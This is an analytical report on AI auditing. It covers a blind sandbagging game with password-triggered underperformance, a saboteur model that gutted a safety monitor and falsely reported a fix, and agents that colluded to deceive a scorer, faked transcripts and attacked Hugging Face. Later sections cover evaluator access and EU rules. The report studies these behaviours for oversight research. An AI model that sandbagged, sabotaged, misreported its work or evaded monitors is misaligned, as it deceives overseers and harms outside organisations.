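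The red team made both sandbagging models by training Llama-3.3-70B to imitate a much weaker Llama. Cedar imitated the weaker model on most tasks unless the prompt began with a password. Oak did so only on hacking exercises, and only when its tool list was indented by four spaces instead of two. Two of the honest models had odd habits that the red team hoped would cause false alarms. Baobab overused double negatives (as did Oak), and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew, the third honest model, was the weak Llama padded with layers that do nothing.

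For the first 160 person-hours, the blue team could read activations and try any prompt, but could not train the models or use gradients. For the next 80, it could also train them.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase | Deception probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% | High scores on many tests |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% | Failed a check, so the team ignored it |
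| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% | False alarms on double negatives |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% | False alarm from a poor baseline |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% | Less consistently high than Cedar's |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". It had relied mainly on reading transcripts and on prompts meant to bring out hidden ability. Neither exposed Cedar's hidden ability, because its mistakes closely resembled those of a weaker model. Both methods also made honest models look suspicious. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts flagged the model's 49.9% accuracy as suspiciously close to half, and apparently irrelevant prompts sometimes raised honest models' scores.

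The activations gave a better indication. The blue team had trained linear probes on true and false statements that followed an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's deception scores were high at both a middle layer and the last one, more consistently than any other model's. After the game, the researchers supplied Cedar's password and its scores fell. The difference remained when they controlled for whether each answer was correct. But they were puzzled that, at noughts and crosses, the probe tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played well than when it blundered.

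The blue team did not act on this evidence because it wasn't sure what the probes had learned to detect. It knew that double negatives were setting them off but had no good way to correct for that. It also had to choose a baseline, because the same raw probe score can mean different things in different models. Suppose a model averages 1.4 on the tests and 0.6 on a handful of ordinary conversations. The gap of 0.8 looks suspicious, but if a larger and more varied set of conversations averages 1.3, the gap shrinks to 0.1. Maple's false alarm disappeared this way when the researchers used a broader baseline. The same step could hide a dishonest model if its activations also looked deceptive in ordinary conversation, because its test scores would then seem normal by comparison.

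The team had one useful check, which was to tell each model to underperform and see whether the probe's score rose. Oak's score did not rise, so the team disregarded that probe. This prevented a mistake but left the team without any evidence from internals about Oak, the model that sandbagged selectively.

Taylor and colleagues studied three methods that used only text, four that used internals and three that trained the model. They tried three of the four internal methods only after the game, when they knew the answers. Probes trained on sandbagging did about as well as the deception probes, and adding noise to the weights was unreliable. Sparse autoencoders showed features for hedging and refusal in the two sandbagging models. But the strongest feature in the original, honest Llama during the tests was also related to refusal, so an auditor using this method might have flagged that model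 too.

Training on one correct example did more than any internal method to change the verdicts. It accounts for most of the rise in the blue team's suspicion of Cedar. Later analysis found that it would also have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try it on Oak. The method also raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, so the team continued to suspect Baobab, even though it was an honest model.

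Fine-tuning requires control over a model's weights, but it doesn't require anyone to interpret the model's activations, and a developer can offer it as a service without releasing the weights. The game is therefore stronger evidence for letting evaluators train a model than for letting them read its internals.

The results might differ for a model that started sandbagging on its own. The red team trained the behaviour in directly, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing, which removed a clue that might have helped an auditor. However, the rules barred the red team from training models to defeat probes, and a dishonest developer could do that. The main game had only one blue team and two sandbagging models, too few to calculate a reliable detection rate. Anthropic's AuditBench, released in March 2026, offers a larger sample of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours.

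### Catching an overt saboteur

A third blind test used the kind of audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless versions. They did not train the saboteurs to avoid detection. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur emptied the lists of warning signs the monitor searched for and reported that it had fixed the service.

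An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify five models as saboteurs or harmless, and got all five right. Bowman's estimated probability that a model was a saboteur was above 97% for the actual saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models.

The automated auditor's summaries and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had correctly flagged most of the individual incriminating transcripts, but they made little difference to average scores across thousands of transcripts. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

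Treutlein and colleagues report no method based on activations. The automated auditor had more access than most users, since it could write the opening of a model's response and read its private reasoning, but both involve only text. After the game, the researchers gave one saboteur the words "The next time I'm deployed", and it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

When a model doesn't try to hide, reading transcripts carefully can be enough to catch it. A model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch, because no single transcript would be incriminating. An auditor would have to notice that its performance was too low on average, which the blue team failed to do in the sandbagging game.

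### Internals in developers' safety reports

Real models come with no known correct answers against which to check findings, but it is still possible to ask whether evidence from internals changed a developer's conclusions. The table covers the best-documented cases.

| Model | Evidence from internals | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Behaviour with signs of test awareness suppressed | Reduced confidence in a perfect test score, but the model still did no worse than older ones |
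| Claude Opus 4.6 | Descriptions of activations before it replied in the wrong language | Led researchers to faulty training data |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Descriptions of activations while it broke a rule and hid an exploit | Suggested a motive that the output did not show |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Scores for how strongly test awareness was linked to its choices | Unclear, since Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much behaviour changed |
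| OpenAI's Astra | Activation classifiers that run while it works | Can lead staff to pause an activity |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini | Probes for harmful requests | Helps stop misuse, but is not evidence about the model's own aims |

The Opus 4.6 case is the clearest success. With Mythos Preview, the transcript already showed the forbidden action, and the activations added a possible reason for it. The evidence on Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5.2 is mainly about how far to trust other tests. None of these findings is publicly known to have reversed a decision to release a model.

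OpenAI and Google DeepMind have mostly described using internals to monitor deployed models. OpenAI's classifiers are designed to detect misbehaviour by the model itself, so their alarms could become evidence in a safety report if outsiders knew how often the alarms were right.

Outside evaluators have usually had to work from text. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. They had the full chain of thought for Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, but not for GPT-5.

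### METR's review of Anthropic's risk case

Internals are one of many kinds of evidence in a developer's overall judgement of risk. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, one of which is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The report gives four reasons for this claim: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the particular training these models received, and its alignment assessment of them. Evidence from internals would enter mainly through the alignment assessment.

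Anthropic separately addresses misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It claims that the expected harm from unknown cases is low, but not that such cases are very unlikely. This caution seems justified, since Oak's flaw appeared only in certain contexts and the deception probe missed it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training had been shown to work. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that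 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They saw any evidence from activations only through Anthropic's written account, which they could check for consistency but not reproduce. For METR's (2026) earlier review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic provided other material as well as the unredacted report.

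If limited capability is the main reason for thinking the risk is low, better evidence from internals would probably have changed METR's August verdict very little. It would matter much more for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because the argument for low risk would then depend on the safeguards and the model's inclinations. METR found the evidence on both weak.

### The Hugging Face investigation

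In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's own 51-page report.

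The text was enough to reconstruct most of what happened. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. They recognised that the attack was out of scope, but joined because they thought it would help the group. When they wrote about falsifying their transcripts, the reasoning METR saw was always about the scorer and never about people. Text might also have been enough to prevent the attack. OpenAI says, in a passage Henry quotes, that its chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

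But the transcripts were not fully reliable. In about 7% of them, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases METR found were small tests, though it could not rule out subtler cases. Many transcripts were also millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the reading. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied.

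Logs kept outside the agents' control would be better evidence of which commands the agents had really run, since activations would not have revealed this. A probe could perhaps have helped people handle the amount of text by picking out passages where an agent seemed to be planning a deception, so that they could read those first.

Storing all the activations for later study would have been impractical. In a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 3.5 megabytes of residual stream per token, a transcript of five million tokens would take up 17.5 terabytes, and 1,300 such transcripts about 23 petabytes. Investigators can instead run the saved text through the model again, which Oldfield and colleagues found loses little information. But after the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. METR could not query it, and OpenAI said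 its own researchers couldn't either.

Henry argues that the model seemed unreadable only because nobody had examined its internals. The post acknowledges that the tools for reading such long episodes are young, and that Henry's own probes detect concepts, not intentions. It also cites work in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. Without the internals, the agents' stated motives seem to have gone untested, but it doesn't follow that the internals would have changed the account of what happened.

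In its requests for future investigations, METR gives priority to steps that don't require interpreting activations. According to The Decoder, it wants the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. For deeper investigations, it would also like developers to retrain models without parts of the data. These steps would help establish what a model does in similar situations and where it learned to do it, which the Hugging Face investigation did not cover.

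### Anthropic's investigations of its own models

Anthropic also found its incidents by searching text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

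A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four cases. It missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this set, which contained the fourth case, in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first search missed the fourth case because its set of records was incomplete, which no analysis of activations would have corrected.

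A month later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the July test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and had deliberately switched on internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic studied one of these transcripts in depth and then the other eight.

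These investigators could still run the model they were studying, whereas METR's could not run the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic also has the weights of Mythos 5, so it could test whether the model attacked because it believed its targets were simulated, as it often wrote in AISI's replays. Researchers could suppress the directions that represent a simulation and see whether the attacks became rarer. This experiment would need the same controls as other steering experiments.

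### How mature the methods are

In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-profits and universities to judge how well people can oversee AI systems. The table gives Taylor's summary of their main judgements.

| Method or source of evidence | Judgement in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The most informative source at present, but under significant pressure |
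| Actions alone | A minimum level of oversight that is not sufficient by itself |
| Tests of behaviour | Models that recognise tests already threaten some alignment audits |
| Linear probes | Starting to be used in some production systems |
| More advanced methods for reading internals | In experimental use for audits, but not mature enough for broad safety-critical use |
| Training models to be honest or to act as better monitors | Mostly at an early stage, with doubts about how well it generalises |

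The researchers consider internals a promising backup, but one that cannot yet make up for losses elsewhere. This fits the blind tests, in which a simple probe gave a correct warning that the investigators had no good way to confirm.

Taylor is personally somewhat more optimistic about the present. When researchers give a model a hidden goal that it is aware of, auditors can usually find the goal, either through internals or by writing the start of the model's answer for it. Flaws that a model isn't aware of are usually much harder to find, and Taylor's examples include the most difficult sandbagging models. Auditors most need internals in these cases, because asking the model won't help, but reading internals has also worked least well there.

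Internals may also become harder to read. Taylor wants researchers to measure whether reinforcement learning changes how a model represents concepts, since such a change could make it harder to train effective probes afterwards. *Loss of Oversight* also recommends that developers keep the most informative sources of evidence out of training, so that models don't learn to defeat them, and keep enough records to reproduce worrying behaviour. About two months later, the Hugging Face investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that accounted for most of the agents.

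## How access is granted, what it can leak and who receives it

Developers often grant access piece by piece, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face investigation, so evaluators need to know which pieces to ask for. Most methods for reading or changing internals need much less than a copy of the weights.

### The least access each method needs

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators can only query the model, but they see its chain of thought and can switch off its input and output filters. They can also query versions saved during training and a version without safety training. AL2 adds log-probabilities, control over token sampling, the filters' responses, and fine-tuning on the evaluators' own examples. AL3 adds activations, gradients, all the logits, and the ability to choose what fine-tuning rewards.

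The table pairs methods from earlier sections with the least access each one needs and the lowest of these levels that provides it.

| Method | Least access it needs | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| Varying prompts and reading chains of thought | Queries | AL1 |
| Calculating how likely a rare answer is | Log-probabilities of that answer's tokens | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning to bring out a hidden ability | A service that trains the model on the evaluator's examples | AL2 |
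| Running a finished probe | Activations at the layers it uses, or only the probe's scores | AL3 |
| Training a new probe or sparse autoencoder | Activations on many texts | AL3 |
| Steering and activation patching | Permission to change activations during a run | AL3 |
| Attribution graphs and gradient-based attacks | Gradients | AL3 |
| Adding noise to the weights, or finding glitch tokens | The weights, or a service that runs the test on them | Not listed |

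Most of what Anderljung and colleagues requested in 2023 (activations, attention and embeddings) therefore falls under the top level, alongside gradients. This is a little odd, because Charnock and colleagues' general description of grey-box access, the basis of AL2, includes viewing neuron activations. Activations from a single layer reveal much less than gradients do, so a developer could reasonably offer them at AL2.

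AL2 is also more useful than its middle position suggests, because it includes the fine-tuning that changed the verdicts most in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game.

Deeper access also takes time to use. Charnock and colleagues point out that log-probabilities can partly make up for a short evaluation, because an evaluator who has them needs fewer samples. But evaluators with only a few days usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and experimental methods such as attacks on activations take even longer. AL3 therefore allows more than 20 business days.

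### Sending the test to the model

An evaluator can use a model's activations without receiving a copy of them. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that sends the experiment to the model instead. NNsight is a programming library, and NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is a service that runs large open models for researchers.

The researcher writes code that specifies which numbers to read or change, and at which layer. NNsight records these operations as a graph and sends the graph to the server, which inserts the operations into the model's calculation. The server runs the modified calculation and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. In one example, the code sets three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to 10 while the model processes "The truth is the". This makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth", and the server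 needs to return only the output.

Petals, another system for sharing large models, sends the activations to the user's computer for editing, then takes them back to run the remaining layers. In tests of activation patching, NDIF was much faster because it sent only the results. It also lets several researchers share one loaded model without their changes affecting each other. This sharing makes even open models easier to study, since running one with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of graphics memory.

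NDIF serves only models with public weights, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could technically use the same design for models whose weights are secret. They also describe Garçon, a system Anthropic built so that its own researchers could inspect and modify large models remotely.

A developer offering this service to outsiders would have to limit what the code can return. If evaluators can save every activation, the interface protects the weights but little else. A limit of one score per transcript would protect much more, but it would suit someone running a finished probe better than someone exploring an unfamiliar model.

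The developer could also read the evaluator's code, find out what a test measures and train the model to pass it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argued in a 2025 position paper that evaluating proprietary systems effectively requires privacy for both the developer and the evaluator.

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer could load the weights and the evaluator the tests, and only the agreed results would come out. A related tool, the zero-knowledge proof, could let a developer prove that a particular model produced a result without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues think these tools probably need to become easier to operate and more efficient on large calculations before anyone can rely on them at scale. Enclaves also still require all parties to be online at the same time.

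Evaluators can also work at the developer's offices, on its machines. Other industries manage similar access with measures such as supervised reading rooms, background checks, accounts that expire automatically and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. The Hugging Face investigators worked at OpenAI, but only with text.

### How much data internals produce

Running the test next to the model also avoids moving a great deal of data. Consider a model with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, the dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B. If each number takes up two bytes, the residual stream for one token takes up

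$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 1.3 megabytes. A transcript of 100,000 tokens takes up 131 gigabytes.

Attention weights grow much faster, because each token has a weight for itself and for every earlier token. With 64 heads in each layer and $n$ tokens, they take up

$$80 \times 64 \times \frac{n(n+1)}{2} \times 2 \text{ bytes},$$

which is about 51 terabytes for 100,000 tokens. A transcript twice as long would double the size of the residual stream and quadruple that of the attention weights.

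The table shows how long each kind of data would take to send at 60 megabytes per second, roughly the network speed in Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' comparison with Petals.

| Data for a 100,000-token transcript | Size | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| One probe score per token | 0.2 megabytes | Under a second |
| Residual stream at one layer | 1.6 gigabytes | 27 seconds |
| All logits, for a vocabulary of 128,000 | 26 gigabytes | 7 minutes |
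| Residual stream at every layer | 131 gigabytes | 36 minutes |
| All attention weights | 51 terabytes | 10 days |

Copying internals also slows the model down. Yu and colleagues tested their tool, DMI-Lib, on open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Recording activations at seven points in every layer slowed batch processing by 0.4–6.8% with DMI-Lib, 34–60% with PyTorch hooks, the standard method, and 54–71% with NNsight. NNsight's slowdown was large partly because the test required copying every recorded activation out of the graphics processor, while an NDIF user can request a single result.

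Even DMI-Lib could not keep up when exporting attention weights. In a stress test that exported everything, including those weights, runs took 6.7 to 8.3 times as long as normal. Letting the tool skip some requests cut one of these runs from 7.9 times the normal duration to 1.6 times.

Attention is therefore the hardest to grant of the three items in the 2023 request. It has also often added little to predictions, so an evaluator who has to drop an item in negotiations should probably drop attention first.

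### What can leak

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven risks, drawing on 39 experts, including evaluators, developers and security specialists. Four concern the model: theft, reconstruction of its abilities, manipulation, and ways around its safeguards. The other three are more ordinary security failures: accidental exposure, compromised login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. These three can happen even when an evaluator can only query the model. The project, which Google supported, did not cover access for regulators.

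Output scores can reveal how a model is built. In the example above, the model computes each list of 128,000 scores from only 8,192 numbers, so the lists can vary in only that many independent ways. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that outsiders can work out a model's width from such scores. Charnock and colleagues cite the result as a risk of grey-box access and add that an attacker might also recover an embedding layer.

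A model's width is a trade secret that could help competitors estimate its size, but knowing it does not let anyone run the model. A developer can reveal less by returning only the probability of the answer an evaluator asked about, which is enough for many tests.

Activations might help a competitor copy a model's abilities. Yu and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one on a test of common sense. The table shows how accurate the smaller models were when they learned from different information.

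| What the student learned from | 9 layers | 18 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answers only | 29.5% | 43.0% | 57.2% |
| The larger model's output scores | 33.8% | 52.2% | 62.8% |
| Its output scores and activations | 36.2% | 55.1% | 64.8% |

Activations added 2–3 percentage points to the gain from output scores, so most of the benefit in this test came from the scores, which Charnock and colleagues place at AL2. The students also started with layers copied from the larger model, which a competitor without the weights could not do. Charnock and colleagues raise the possibility that someone with activations and gradients could recover some of the weights.

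Internals can also reveal what users wrote. Anyone who has the embedding table can read the text directly from the input embeddings. The text is harder to recover from later activations, but Li and colleagues showed that a trained model can do it. Developers should protect the activations from a private conversation as carefully as the conversation. Evaluators can avoid the problem by running the model on prompts they wrote themselves.

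Deeper access is not always more dangerous. AL1 includes a version of the model without safety training, and a malicious evaluator could get more help with a cyberattack from that version than from a file of activations. Details of how a safety filter fails would also help attackers. Evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally pass trade secrets between them, even if they never see an activation.

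The usual safeguards are to keep the weights on the developer's servers, give each evaluator only the access their task requires, record what they do, and have them sign confidentiality agreements. Bulk exports of activations fit poorly with these safeguards. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly the same size as the residual stream for one long transcript. A system that detects theft by monitoring large outgoing transfers could easily fail to distinguish them.

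### What European rules require

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether the developer is complying with the law, if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate a risk that could affect the EU as a whole. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *Article 92*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets the Commission request access through programming interfaces or other appropriate technical means, including source code, but does not mention weights or activations.

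The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission may request access to, including model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". This last item would cover both reading activations and steering. The Commission may also ask for any access that the developer's employees have. It can require the developer to switch off logging that would record the evaluation, which would make it harder for the developer to learn what the tests are. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

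These rules could give evaluators nearly everything in the table of methods. But the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and only the Commission can demand it. An organization such as METR would benefit only if the Commission appointed it or its staff as independent experts.

When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Many people who have tested leading models have probably had such contracts. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) proposed a compromise on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI safety rules. Experts could have no current ties to developers, but past ties would not count against them until August 2028, when stricter rules would begin.

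Uuk also criticised the draft for not requiring experts to declare conflicts of interest, and the final version requires this. Another request was for explicit access to models both with and without their safety measures. The adopted article on access doesn't name these versions, though its list of possible kinds of access is open-ended.

Uuk supports access to weights partly because METR said its early evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Weights would certainly have let METR try more methods, but they might not have been enough to detect sandbagging. The blue team in the sandbagging game could read activations throughout and still failed to identify most of the models correctly.

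### What counts as "appropriate" access

Developers can also sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which describes how to meet the Act's requirements. The vice-chairs of the working groups for its safety and security chapter include Markus Anderljung, who was also the lead author of the 2023 paper that requested access to internals.

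The Code is more specific than that paper about which internals might help. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, it requires developers to give independent external evaluators adequate access, such as to activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the model versions with the fewest safety measures. A developer doesn't need external evaluators if its model is already known to be about as safe as another model, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after a reasonable effort.

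How much access a signatory must provide is still open to interpretation. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can mean best practice (AL1), the state of the art (AL2) or something more innovative (AL3), with AL1 as the minimum. On that reading, a developer may never have to provide activations, even though they are an example of good access. Charnock and colleagues add that following best practice is not always enough to comply, and suggest AL3 for models whose release depends on the evaluation's results.

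Another standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access required therefore depends on the question an evaluator is trying to answer. Queries and fine-tuning might be enough to test whether a model can write malware, but access that excluded activations would be hard to call sufficient for a claim that a model has no hidden awareness of being tested.

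The Commission has begun by requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's hacking incidents. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

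The two companies had voluntarily provided documents, which the Office judged insufficient. However, legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents. A request for information does not give anyone access to a model, but an inadequate answer could give the Commission grounds to evaluate one.

### What evaluators receive in practice

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that white-box access "has not been piloted by external evaluators on closed source models". Evaluators could usually only query the models, and sometimes they could also see chains of thought. The paper relied on public information, so it could have missed confidential arrangements.

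Some evaluators have received parts of AL2. Developers have at various times let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data, adjust how tokens are sampled and see log-probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation details of how their safeguards work, filter scores and known weaknesses. Attackers would probably value that information more than a sample of activations, so the two developers have already trusted government testers with very sensitive material.

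Evaluators have often had little time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with full access to the model's activations, they could hardly have repeated Anthropic's steering experiments in that time.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes most third-party assessments as based on public information and public products. When developers share more, they usually set the terms in individual contracts that outsiders rarely see. Developers can also influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

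Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much confidence each justifies. The lowest level matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, relies less on a developer's own statements and covers the whole company. At the top level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the upper two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

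An evaluator who receives activations from a developer still has to trust that they came from the model being audited, and that this is the model the public will use. Access to internals therefore doesn't by itself make an audit independent of the developer.

### Why developers hold back

Developers reasonably worry about security because a leak could expose their most valuable assets. Hurel and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers restrict access because nobody has properly mapped the risks, and evaluators then lack the information they need to do their work. They propose safeguards for each risk and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible. Interfaces that return only results would also address much of the concern about weights, because the weights would stay on the developer's servers.

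Access also takes staff time. Someone has to build the interface, supervise visitors and explain how the model works, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest shared standards, so that the parties negotiate less, and one staff member to coordinate each evaluation. Long evaluations can still delay a release, and a model may change so much in 20 business days that the results no longer describe the final version.

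Some developers may see less need for deep access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, says outside assessments can complement a company's own "where appropriate". A company that regards outside testing mainly as a check on its own results will want to decide how far it goes. Brundage and colleagues reply that self-assessment has a poor record in other industries, and that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms.

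Charnock and colleagues argue that because companies often volunteer for external assessments, the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the drawbacks. This doesn't follow, since a company may find query-based tests worthwhile and still decide that sharing activations is not.

Developers could also object that the measured benefits of internals are small. In the fairest comparisons so far, predictions made with internals have rarely been much better than those of a good reader of the text. But most of that evidence comes from small open models, and outsiders can't repeat the comparisons on leading closed models without the access they are asking for. In a modest pilot, an evaluator could supply a probe, the developer could run it on agreed transcripts, and both could compare its scores with those of someone who had read only the text. The evaluator could include some cases with known answers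 to check that the developer ran the probe properly.

### Evaluators inside the company

In November 2026, the AI Office invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluation", a more ambitious arrangement. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines it as giving qualified outsiders employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Evaluators could use the developer's own tools for reading activations, so nobody would need to build a separate interface. They would also have time to learn how a model behaves before deciding what to measure.

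The call gives examples of what evaluators might get, including models used only inside the company, training data, monitoring systems, records of incidents and advance notice of new training methods. It does not specifically mention weights or activations. An evaluator who wanted to run probes might have to negotiate for that access separately, even if the company's own researchers run them routinely.

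Working inside a company for months could also make evaluators less independent. The AI Office asks whether individual evaluators should rotate and whether they should have to wait before moving between evaluation and industry jobs. It also asks what evaluators may publish, on what grounds a developer may delay or redact a report, and how the report should show what is missing. The workshop will take place in January 2027.
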